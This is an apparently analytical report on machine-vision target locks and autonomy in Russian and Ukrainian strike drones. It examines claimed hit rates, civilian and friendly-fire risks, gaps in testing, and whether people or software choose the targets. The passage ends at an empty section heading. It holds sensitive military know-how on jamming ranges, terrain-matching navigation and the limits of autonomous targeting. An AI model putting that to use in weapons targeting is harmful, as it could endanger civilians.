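Russian developers kept working on machine vision while fiber-optic drones spread. In June 2024 they presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone shaped like a small version of the long-range Geran, and in mid-May 2025 they announced that serial production had begun. Militarnyi's *Russia Develops Front-Line Mini-Shahed Drone Called Tyuvik* names the developer as the Stratim design bureau and gives a range of up to 30 km, a payload of about 2 kg and a top speed of 180 km/h. The drone reportedly navigates by comparing camera images with a stored map, so it needs neither satellite navigation nor a link to the pilot. www1.ru's *Serial production of the mini-version of the "Geran" drone has begun* (2025) called it almost impossible to jam. Its developers claim that it has passed combat tests.

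The developers say that operators choose the Tyuvik's targets and the drone then strikes them by itself. How much control the operator has depends on when they mark the target. An operator who marks a vehicle on live video seconds before impact does what the Lancet's operator did. But a Tyuvik needs at least ten minutes to fly 30 km, and a truck moving at 40 km/h can travel almost 7 km in that time. If the operator marked the truck before launch, the drone would have to find it again with nobody watching, and the software could select a different truck.

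The simplest kind of lock has become common on the Molniya, the cheap attack drone that Russia has also fitted with fiber-optic cable. Bondar reports that after the operator locks onto a target, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. All the mass-produced versions have these basic functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Much of the difference is due to price, since a basic Molniya started at around $300 and a Lancet costs an estimated $50,000. Because the Molniya tracks contrast and motion, it seems especially prone to the kind of error in the debris video, although Bondar gives no figures for how often its lock slips.

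Bondar cites reports that better sensors and neural networks retrained on more data now let the Lancet aim for weak points on particular vehicles. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" during the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job" even against fast armoured vehicles. Bondar traces the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires. By this account, the operator still chooses the target, and a ground station sends the target's coordinates and image to the Lancet.

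Other accounts disagree about how much the Lancet does without an operator. ZALA says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who spoke to Bondar's institute thought the flight path in the video looked like a person was steering. In May 2026, www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"* (2026) claimed that the Lancet finds, identifies and attacks targets without an operator in the final part of its flight. Two months earlier, Ukraine's military intelligence had said that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia was trying to add elements of autonomous targeting, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). The evidence suggests that the Lancet's lock has improved since 2024 but that an operator still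 chooses the target.

Kalashnikov is now promoting a larger weapon, the Kub-10ME. The company claims it has an AI-supported homing seeker, a range of more than 100 km and a warhead of around 10 kg (Rozouvan, 2026, *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'*).

### If the debris had been a van

When the lock slipped in January 2024, Russia lost a drone and the armoured vehicle was spared. If a civilian van had stood where the debris was, the same error could have killed the people inside. Under the Pentagon's definitions, that would be an unintended engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon, as with any slipped lock. The Lancet's fuse would probably not have prevented it. Faragasso describes a rangefinder that sets off the warhead at a set distance from the target, to defeat protective cages, and it would presumably do the same near a van.

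A tracker is also more likely to slip to a van than to debris, because it drifts most easily to something that resembles the marked object. A civilian truck parked beside an army truck is therefore at particular risk. Friendly troops face a similar problem in close fighting, since both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Classification software would not solve this, because it would label both Russian and Ukrainian T-72s as tanks.

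The danger is mostly close to the target, because the software searches near the target's last position. By checking the surroundings before marking a target, a crew can avoid much of this danger in open country, but much less of it in a city. On 16 March 2026 a Lancet came down near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone* cites a claim by Defense Express that this drone carried artificial intelligence.

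Even so, a target lock may cause fewer unintended engagements than letting a jammed drone coast on inertia. That depends on how often the lock slips, and neither army has published that figure.

Outsiders would struggle to estimate from videos how often the target lock fails. The January error was easy to recognise because nobody aims a Lancet at debris. If the drone had hit a second armoured vehicle, viewers would probably have counted the strike as a success. If it had hit a van, the Russian side would have had good reason not to publish the video.

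## Add-on guidance modules for Ukrainian FPV drones

In February 2024, as the "Target Locked" message was disappearing from Lancet videos, Ukraine's digital transformation minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that his country would soon have its own equivalent of the Lancet with machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukrainian companies took a cheaper route than ZALA by putting the target lock into an add-on module, a small computer board with software and often a camera, which a workshop can fit to an FPV drone worth about $500. With the modules in common use, the pilot selects the target.

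### What the modules do in flight

Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law in 2023, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The company makes the TFL-1, a module with a camera and a computer board that fits between the two rails that normally hold the drone's front camera. In March 2026 IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that the module cost about $50 and increased strike success by up to four times. A year earlier CSIS had reported a price of $50 to $100.

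In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a separate neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline to refit the square to its edges. In principle, this limits the drift of a simple tracker. But the network has to tell the truck from its surroundings, which is hardest among trees or when the picture is poor.

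Drone manufacturers told CSIS that another module, the VGI-9, was one of the most widely used. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission to enable targeting, so Russian troops who recover the drone cannot use that function. The screen shows how strong the control signal is relative to the noise. If jamming starts to overpower the signal, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it and locks on. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards thinner armour.

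Cruise control partly solves the problem of jammers along the front line, but it sends an armed drone forward on a fixed heading with nobody steering. CSIS does not say what the VGI-9 does if the link never returns.

The ZIR kit, whose name means "eyesight" in Ukrainian, adds recognition software that proposes targets to the pilot. Its maker claims it locks on from 1 km away, can operate without the pilot up to 3 km away, and strikes with a precision of about 90 cm, even against vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (November 2024) reported that ZIR could recognise seven types of target. The list in CSIS's study includes civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. CSIS does not explain whether the software uses these classes to avoid civilians or because soldiers also drive such vehicles, and the vehicle type alone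 does not identify who is inside.

Foreign suppliers provide similar kits. One is the Skynode S from the software company Auterion, which the Pentagon has sent to Ukraine in a $50 million deployment, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Kohanets, in *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming*, describes foreign-supplied "strike kits" that, like the TFL-1, let an FPV drone home in by camera during the final phase of flight.

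Some modules also use software to identify the object the pilot has marked. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex said his guidance system had a memory trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he places the mark when a car is still 2 or 3 km away, the system adjusts to the car. This helps when the picture is poor, but the software then determines which object the mark refers to, and if two cars are close together, it may select the one the pilot did not mean. The attack would then have moved some way from pilot-designated towards self-selecting without anyone changing a setting.

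### A few seconds to mark the target

A module can only help if the pilot sees the target before jamming cuts the link. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 m, close to the 300 m in the earlier worked example. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which shows how long a pilot needs. The signal dropped out several times early in the recording. After 56 seconds the screen showed that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later the drone had locked on, and the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking".

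At 100 km/h a drone covers about 170 m in six seconds, so if the jammer's radius is 300 m, the pilot has to make out the target from about 470 m. The Ukrainian developer who called the technology "raw" in May 2025 said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. He also said that crews struggled to get quadcopters within locking range at all, although guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

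Two months earlier, CSIS had given a more optimistic account, reporting that recognition ranges had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat. If the drone flies at 100 km/h, a pilot who can recognise the target from 1 km has 25 seconds to mark it before the drone enters the jammed zone. From 500 m, the pilot has about seven seconds, and from 350 m less than two. Slowing down or hovering gives the pilot more time but makes the drone easier to shoot down.

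Better optics would widen the window. With the 640-pixel camera in the Lancet example, a 7 m truck at 1 km is only about 4 pixels long, so ZIR's claim implies a sharper camera or a narrower field of view. Narrowing the view from 60 to 13 degrees would make the truck about 20 pixels long, but the picture would cover a strip only about 220 m wide at that distance, making it harder for the pilot to find a moving vehicle. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from early 2026, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Jack says that successful locking often depends on the number of pixels on the target, and that good sensors, especially thermal ones, are expensive.

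The board is only part of the cost, because some drones also need a digital camera instead of an analogue one. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, estimates that installing a simple targeting system costs about $150 per drone.

### Where the 70 to 80 percent comes from

CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, though people often quote them as measurements. CSIS says several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct.

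That agreement lends the figure some support, but the interviewees were not necessarily independent of one another. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 percent. Eight months later, CSIS published a similar figure as an observed result. Some of the people who confirmed it may have been repeating the earlier forecast, and the manufacturers among them had modules to sell.

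CSIS did not run a controlled trial. It doesn't report the number of sorties or compare the same crews attacking similar targets with and without a module. Such a comparison would also have to cover the same weeks, because jamming changes quickly. Makarchuk said in mid-2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, so comparing this month's drones with last year's would not show much about the module's effect.

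The interviewees also defined success loosely. CSIS explains that crews expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. It would probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily where it would do the most damage. By that standard, a drone that explodes against a tank's thickest armour may be a success even if the tank drives away. In the Ukrainian FPV team's record described earlier, Jajcay counted only drones that hit the intended target and exploded.

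Jajcay's record suggests that the interviewees counted success differently than he did. About 10 of every 53 drones that reached their target did not explode. If warheads are equally unreliable elsewhere, a crew whose drones all reached their targets would succeed only 81 percent of the time by his standard. To achieve a rate of 80 percent, a crew could lose almost no drones to jamming, bad weather or a lost target lock.

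The interviewees may also have left out drones lost before locking onto a target. If a crew loses a third of its drones before the pilot can mark a target, and three quarters of the rest hit, a developer who counts from the moment of locking will report 75 percent, while a commander who counts from launch will report 50 percent. CSIS does not say which method its interviewees used.

The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled operators typically reached only 30 to 50 percent. Going from 10 to 80 percent is an eightfold improvement, but going from 50 to 70 percent is only a 1.4-fold one. CSIS's summary, that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed", fits a crew that starts at about 20 percent. The Fourth Law's "up to four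 times" can apply only to a crew that starts at 25 percent or less, since quadrupling a higher rate would exceed 100 percent.

### Drones spent per hit

The average number of drones used per hit is 1 divided by the success rate. The table is based on the assumption that attempts are independent, as is the earlier estimate of how many drones a crew must launch, so its numbers for low success rates are probably too small under jamming.

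| Success rate | Whose figure | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Misses per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | CSIS, without guidance (low) | 10 | 22 | 9 |
| 20% | CSIS, without guidance (high) | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| 43% | Jajcay's team | 2.3 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | CSIS, best pilots | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | CSIS, with guidance (low) | 1.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | CSIS, with guidance (high) | 1.25 | 2 | 0.25 |

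CSIS reports that crews with guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, at the bottom of CSIS's range. An average or inexperienced crew would therefore see this saving, while skilled pilots already need only two or three drones per hit.

The modules are cheap enough to be worth buying even if their success rate falls well short of 70 to 80 percent. A $50 module adds a tenth to the cost of a $500 sortie, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a tenth, for example from 43 to about 47 percent. At Makarchuk's figure of $150, the rate would have to rise from 43 to 56 percent. If an army buys the modules in large numbers, that is good evidence that they help, but poor evidence that they achieve 70 to 80 percent.

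Fewer misses could also make attacks safer for bystanders. A crew that succeeds 15 percent of the time misses 5.7 times per hit, while one that succeeds 75 percent of the time misses 0.33 times per hit, about a seventeenth as many. But the remaining misses can be more dangerous, because a jammed FPV drone usually falls, while a drone whose lock slips to another object steers into it.

If the CSIS figures are right, a miss with a module would have to be more than 17 times as likely to hurt a bystander as a miss without one before the modules put bystanders at greater risk per target hit. That seems unlikely. The threshold falls to about 6 if the true hit rate with a module is 50 percent. For a crew whose hit rate rises only from 43 to 50 percent, it is about 1.3, and a modest tendency for the guidance to slip onto civilian vehicles could outweigh the benefit.

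### What the crews report

The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, who uses the name Michael, disputed the developers' claims in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by David Hambling. His unit had tried the technology "a couple of times", with inconclusive results. He said the drone could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially hard in summer. He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 percent. He thought the technology was more promising for attacks on cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

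Other units had similar trouble in mid-2025. Bohdan, a pilot with the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the system performed poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said trees confused the software and it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. During one operation near Kharkiv, his crews turned on the AI only after a first drone hit a concealed vehicle. He found the technology most useful when a target was already burning.

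The risk of friendly fire also limits where crews use the software. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas runs a Ukrainian drone project, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best against fixed targets such as radars, typically 40 to 120 km away. Friendly fire is less likely at that distance. She said crews generally avoided using AI targeting near the front line.

Mex, the pilot from the 58th brigade, had a better experience. He described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said his crew could not have hit it without the guidance. His account fits the developer's complaint about short-range cameras, since guidance helps most when distance or terrain would otherwise end the pilot's control.

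The 2026 reports are more favourable, but none gives hit rates with and without a module. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that AI terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. It dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, the analyst with the 413th regiment, said that a significant part of Ukraine's modern drones had a target lock (24 Канал, citing Business Insider). Crews would probably not have kept using the lock so widely if it had remained as poor as Volkov found it.

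An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in early 2026 that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could spot, including tanks in open fields. Detecting a target is harder than following one that a pilot has already found, so an army can reasonably rely on a drone to stay locked on a target without trusting it to find one.

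Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that his company's model identified Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. During a demonstration, the software displayed a percentage above each vehicle. Such a percentage is a confidence score for the label the software has assigned. It can be read as a success rate only if tests show that 80 percent of the objects scored at 80 percent are labelled correctly. Hitting a vehicle also requires much more than labelling it.

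The best estimate is that a lock now brings an ordinary pilot closer to the level of a good one, at least against vehicles in open country. Michael's remark about skilled pilots is consistent with this. The evidence does not support a success rate of 70 to 80 percent across all sorties launched. The 20 to 50 percent that Small Wars Journal collected for 2026 does not show how well the modules work, because units with effective modules and units with ineffective ones could both fall in that range. For example, if half of a unit's drones carried modules and succeeded 75 percent of the time, while the other half succeeded 15 percent of the time, the average would be 45 percent.

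### From workshop to front

Volunteers built some of the early modules. The Ukrainian group Wild Hornets tested one that combined a neural network with a target tracker on a microcomputer assembled from off-the-shelf parts, according to Espreso's *AI, target tracker, microcomputer*. By March 2024 the 60th and 63rd mechanized brigades had tried FPV drones that continued an attack after jamming cut the link. Obozrevatel's *Ukrainian Armed Forces start using FPV drones with auto-guidance* (2024) noted that such drones were still very few.

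Early interest in guidance modules collapsed within months. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that one company entered the market with cheap do-it-yourself kits and no training. Units configured the kits badly, the guidance didn't work, and by June 2024 many had lost interest in guidance systems altogether. Soldiers who had paid for the upgrades themselves were reluctant to pay again.

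Developers kept costs down by starting from open-source computer-vision software and training small models that handle narrow tasks and can run on a cheap chip. CSIS found that they gathered training images from their own combat operations and from social media. The ZIR software, for example, was trained on open-source data. Ukraine's defence ministry also keeps a large set of labelled drone footage. Vetted companies can train models on selected parts of it inside a protected system, so a manufacturer can request footage that matches its own drone's altitude and camera type.

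The ministry then approves a product by assigning it a code in line with NATO standards. This step, known as codification, allows the product to enter service and the state to buy it. CSIS reported that the ministry had begun to codify guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them. This lets a company sell one approved module for many kinds of drone, although fitting the ZIR kit to a new model still takes several weeks to a month. Ukraine approved 140 drone systems in the first nine months of 2024, about one every two days.

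Learning to use the autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, while learning manual control takes many hours of flying. This is one of the modules' main benefits for an army short of pilots. ZIR's maker provides written and video instructions and works with drone schools. Half an hour is enough to learn the controls, but probably not enough to learn when a hedge, a shadow or a similar vehicle nearby makes a lock unsafe. Sakharchuk said that all such systems have limitations that "are not obvious without training".

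Developers retrain their models on new combat footage after the modules are fielded, because both armies use decoys and camouflage, and a model trained on summer images may do badly in snow. A researcher at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews painted their aircraft differently and put tyres on them so that the software would no longer recognise the planes.

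### What testing is on record

Twist Robotics trains its software in a photorealistic simulator and then fine-tunes it on real drones. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched The Fourth Law try out different attack scenarios in test flights to improve its system. ZIR's maker told CSIS about a range test in which a drone flew about three miles without GPS and returned to its starting point. That test did not measure whether the drone hits the right vehicle.

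The defence ministry's team for analysing drone footage has the most rigorous method on record for testing recognition models. It uses a validation set, a collection of images that the developers did not use for training. For a model meant to find a particular Russian tank, the set includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. The team also counts false positives, objects that the software wrongly reports as targets. CSIS describes this as a benchmark for models that analyse footage, and does not say that a guidance module must pass it before it goes on an armed drone.

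CSIS's account of codification does not mention a minimum hit rate, a limit on how often a lock may slip to another object, or trials with civilian vehicles near the target. It also leaves unclear whether the ministry retests a module after its developer retrains the model. This is a serious gap in an otherwise sensible process, because the software used to attack a truck in November may differ from the version officials approved in June. Units also test modules themselves, as Michael's did, but "a couple of times" is too few to reveal rare errors. Even if a module makes no wrong lock in 30 trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent.

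### How many drones carry a module

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones its industry built that year. The government ordered the first batch of 3,000 drones with machine vision that November, according to Euromaidan Press. Vyriy Drone, a Ukrainian manufacturer, later became one of the larger suppliers. When its chief executive announced serial production, he expected several thousand machine-vision drones with thermal cameras by the end of that month, Militarnyi's *Drones with “machine vision” are being mass-produced in Ukraine* reported. According to Kohanets, Vyriy and The Fourth Law have begun mass-producing a drone with the TFL-1 built in.

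Descriptions of the scale since then are less exact.

| Date | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 drones on order, about 0.5% of production | CSIS |
| Early June 2025 | Not yet in use at scale | Institute for the Study of War |
| November 2025 | Dozens of systems, some of them on thousands of drones | Pavlov and Hunder |
| August 2026 | A "significant part" of modern Ukrainian drones has a target lock | 24 Канал |

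The trend is clearly upward, but total production also grew. KSE Institute, a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates that the value of Ukraine's FPV output rose 110 percent in 2025. If the number of FPVs grew as fast, makers would have had to more than double the number fitted with modules to keep the same share.

The share of FPV drones with a target lock is harder to judge because some public statements cover other weapons too. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was "in use virtually everywhere", DroneXL reported, but he was talking about technological weapons in general. Zhluktenko's statement also covers more than FPV drones. Many FPVs now fly by cable, so they need a lock much less. If only a tenth of the three million FPV drones that Ukraine plans to make in 2026 carried a target lock, that would be 300,000 drones, or 30 times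 the 2024 order.

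## Bumblebee, Hornet and Ukraine's tests of self-selecting drones

An add-on module takes over an FPV drone for the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has found the target. The Bumblebee and the Hornet, two drones from ventures of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, have built-in recognition software. Ukrainian crews fly the Hornet as far as 160 km behind the front, and accounts differ on whether a person or the software chooses its targets there. Ukraine has also begun testing drones meant to choose their own targets, although its rules still require a person to approve each strike.

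### The Bumblebee

Schmidt's drone business appears in reports under several names. DroneXL (2026) mentions White Stork and Project Eagle, Axe credits the Hornet to Swift Beat, and the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) credits it to Perennial Autonomy. Reports that name different companies may therefore describe the same drones.

In a New York Times investigation published on 31 December 2025, C. J. Chivers described a Bumblebee drone that lost contact with its operators during an attack on a warehouse at Borysivka and continued without them. He had spent 18 months reporting from Ukrainian front lines, test ranges and drone workshops. Newser's summary of the investigation, *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), ranks the Bumblebee among the most advanced drones of its kind and describes it as a weapon that a crew points at a target.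 By that description, the attack was pilot-designated, because the crew chose the warehouse and the software finished the attack.

A warehouse is a nearly ideal target for a lock because it is large and doesn't move. With the 640-pixel camera from the Lancet example, a building 30 m long covers about 33 pixels at 500 m, compared with 8 for a truck. The strike is good evidence that a Bumblebee can still hit a target after losing its link, but weak evidence that it can hit moving vehicles, and no evidence that its software could have found the warehouse by itself.

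The Bumblebee's software does more than follow a marked patch of image. Soldiers from the Khartiia brigade told 24 Канал in March 2026 that it picks out a particular target from a database, locks on and steers the drone to impact. They also said the drone works with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" could describe Borysivka, where the operators dropped out during the attack, or a drone that a crew launches towards a treeline, set to hit any tank it finds.

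DroneXL reports that Schmidt's drones achieve autonomous hit rates of more than 70 percent. The figure is close to the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS collected for add-on modules, and the same doubts about what counts as a success apply.

### Hornets on the supply roads

The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone for what Ukrainians call "middle strike", attacks between 20 and 200 km behind the front. According to the Kyiv Independent, it costs around $5,000, flies up to 200 km and carries a 5 kg warhead, while a Lancet X-51 with a similar range and warhead costs around $68,000. If seven in ten Hornets hit a target, each hit costs about $7,100. If only three in ten do, each hit costs about $17,000, a quarter of the price of one Lancet. A commander can therefore afford to send Hornets along a road without knowing what targets they will find.

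Before 2026, Ukrainian FPV drones and loitering munitions generally reached 10 to 20 km behind the front, according to Army Recognition, a defence news site. Axe writes that AI-guided middle-strike drones began their relentless attacks on Russian convoys in spring 2026. On 8 May the Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard released video of Hornets over occupied Donetsk and Mariupol, some of them hunting for supply vehicles on the H20 and M14 highways. An officer in the corps said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that his unit covers every road that supplies the Russian troops opposite it, such as the route from Rostov through Mariupol to Donetsk, and that the hunt is a daily, continuous process.

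President Volodymyr Zelensky said in early May that strikes beyond 20 km had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. His count covers all middle-strike weapons, including the FP-2 with its 107 kg warhead, so the Hornet's share can't be worked out from it. The Centre for Information Resilience, which tracks such strikes independently, recorded a 300 percent increase in attacks on Russian air defence and jamming equipment in March and April. That supports the general trend, but Azov's Hornets target trucks, which are not part of that figure.

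Dmytro Putiata, a drone operator in Ukraine's 20th Unmanned Systems Brigade, told the Kyiv Independent that Russian forces had moved depots and command posts from 60–80 km behind the front to 100–120 km or farther. He also claimed that some units had cut their diesel use by up to 20 percent. By mid-July the campaign also targeted fuel deliveries to occupied Crimea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026).

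Civilians also use these highways, which run between occupied cities. The Russian blogger Alexey Zhivov called the flights near Mariupol an alarming signal for civilian logistics as well as for the army. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. Axe published a picture of a Hornet about to hit what he describes as a Russian van. From the air, a van carrying ammunition looks the same as one carrying a family's furniture.

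### Finding the way without satellite navigation

Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that Russian forces often jam or spoof satellite navigation more than 50 km behind the front (RBC-Ukraine, *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry*, 2026). A drone that loses satellite signals can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the errors add up. An undetected 5 m/s crosswind pushes it 3 km off course in ten minutes.

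Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes the ministry's answer, terrain matching. The crew loads high-resolution satellite images onto the drone before launch. In flight, the drone's camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software finds the drone's position by looking for the best match in the stored images. This is similar to a target lock, except that the software matches the camera's view to a map instead of a stored picture of a truck.

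A drone flying at 300 m with a camera that points straight down and has a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 350 m wide. If the image is 640 pixels across, each pixel spans about half a metre, so a match that is off by ten pixels still places the drone within about 5 m of its true position. An enemy cannot jam or spoof this method by radio, because the drone receives no signal. But the method needs a landscape with features. The software may find no good match, or several equally good ones, in snow, fog or a wide stretch of identical fields, and it has nothing to match over open sea.

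A drone that knows its position to within a few metres can hit a bridge or a depot without recognition software. A truck isn't on the map, so the drone needs another way to find it in the last part of the flight. According to the ministry, an operator controls the drone until it reaches a chosen square of the map, the "target grid". The onboard computer then takes over, searches the live video for equipment that matches the patterns in its training, places a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the drone into a dive.

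The ministry also says that the software distinguishes real vehicles from decoys by their geometry, surface texture and heat. According to *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026), the neural network also helps the drones evade air defences. Russian crews have responded by painting zebra-like stripes on their vehicles, which experts think is meant to confuse the recognition software.

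Decoy detection helps an army avoid wasting drones, but it doesn't protect civilians. A civilian truck has the right shape, a metal surface and a warm engine, so it passes all of these checks.

### Who picks the target

Read literally, the ministry's description is of an attack in which the drone selects its own target. People choose the square of the map, and the software finds and marks the vehicle. The description does not mention a pilot who confirms the marker. In other accounts, a person still chooses the target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) says that until now both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. According to 24 Канал, Major Danylo Polozhukho of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment said that his unit's drones lock on, track and steer themselves over the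 last metres, but that it uses none that select and strike targets without an operator.

| Account | Which drones | Who picks the target | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv Independent | Hornet | Not stated; the drone engages "semi-autonomously" | Probably pilot-designated |
| Defence ministry, in Euromaidan Press | Middle-strike drones | Software, within a grid that people chose | Self-selecting, unless a person confirms |
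| Khartiia soldiers, in 24 Канал | Bumblebee | Software identifies it, "with or without" a pilot | Either |
| Polozhukho, in 24 Канал | His own regiment's | An operator | Pilot-designated |
| Meduza | Both armies' drones in large-scale use | An operator | Pilot-designated |

Azov's videos suggest that a person could have been watching on at least some flights. A Hornet that hits a truck can't return with a recording, so its video must have been sent over a link. Army Recognition says that the drones stay connected in flight through Starlink and networks of relays. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink is almost impossible to jam. But the videos come only from flights on which the link worked, so they don't show what a Hornet does when the link fails over the target grid before anyone has confirmed a target.

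Most likely, on most Hornet flights a person sees the target vehicle before the drone dives, while software proposes the target, keeps the lock on it and flies the drone. The same drone could attack without anyone seeing the target first if a crew changed a setting or the link dropped at the right moment. Ukraine could settle the question by publishing what its drones do in those cases.

Software also influences the choice of target before launch. Army Recognition describes PRISMA, a tool that looks for weak points in Russian supply lines and directs strikes to the most valuable bottlenecks. A person may then approve a strike on a truck on a road that a program recommended. Schmidt similarly argues in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that analysis should cover the whole system in which a military sees, decides and strikes, rather than the single drone.

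The risk to civilians depends heavily on which road the drones attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software flags 90 percent of military trucks and 10 percent of civilian ones. On a highway where one truck in five is military, it would flag 18 military and 8 civilian trucks out of every 100, so if it attacked everything it flagged, about three strikes in ten would hit civilians. On a road near the front where four trucks in five are military, it would flag 72 military and 2 civilian trucks, and fewer than three strikes in a hundred would hit civilians. The effect is not specific to these rates, so a test that measures only the software's error rate cannot predict how many civilians it will hit.

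### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have first attacked with drones that select their own targets in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist magazine that Ukraine had launched ten quadcopters with a "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a counter-attack. The drones flew to a set area and searched it with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

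There is little evidence for this. UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers. There is no video of the attack, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. A later inspection can find bodies and a wrecked truck, but it cannot easily determine which weapon was responsible, because both armies were also using artillery and piloted drones on that stretch of front.

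Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, his account does not explain what happened to most of the drones. Three might account for the two soldiers and the truck, and the other seven may have crashed, missed or hit something that the inspectors did not count. The order to kill everything in the area also left the people who drew its borders with all the responsibility for who might be killed. Software that attacks whatever it sees cannot spare a wounded or surrendering soldier.

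The Russian military channel Dva Mayora claimed that Ukraine had gone further, with drones that homed in on people by the outlines of their faces and their body heat. Litnarovych notes in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* that nobody has independently verified this. The part about faces is hard to believe, because a face 50 m away is only about two pixels wide on the 640-pixel camera used above. Homing in on a warm, upright shape is much easier, and a soldier under attack would have trouble telling the two methods apart.

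### The tests in Crimea

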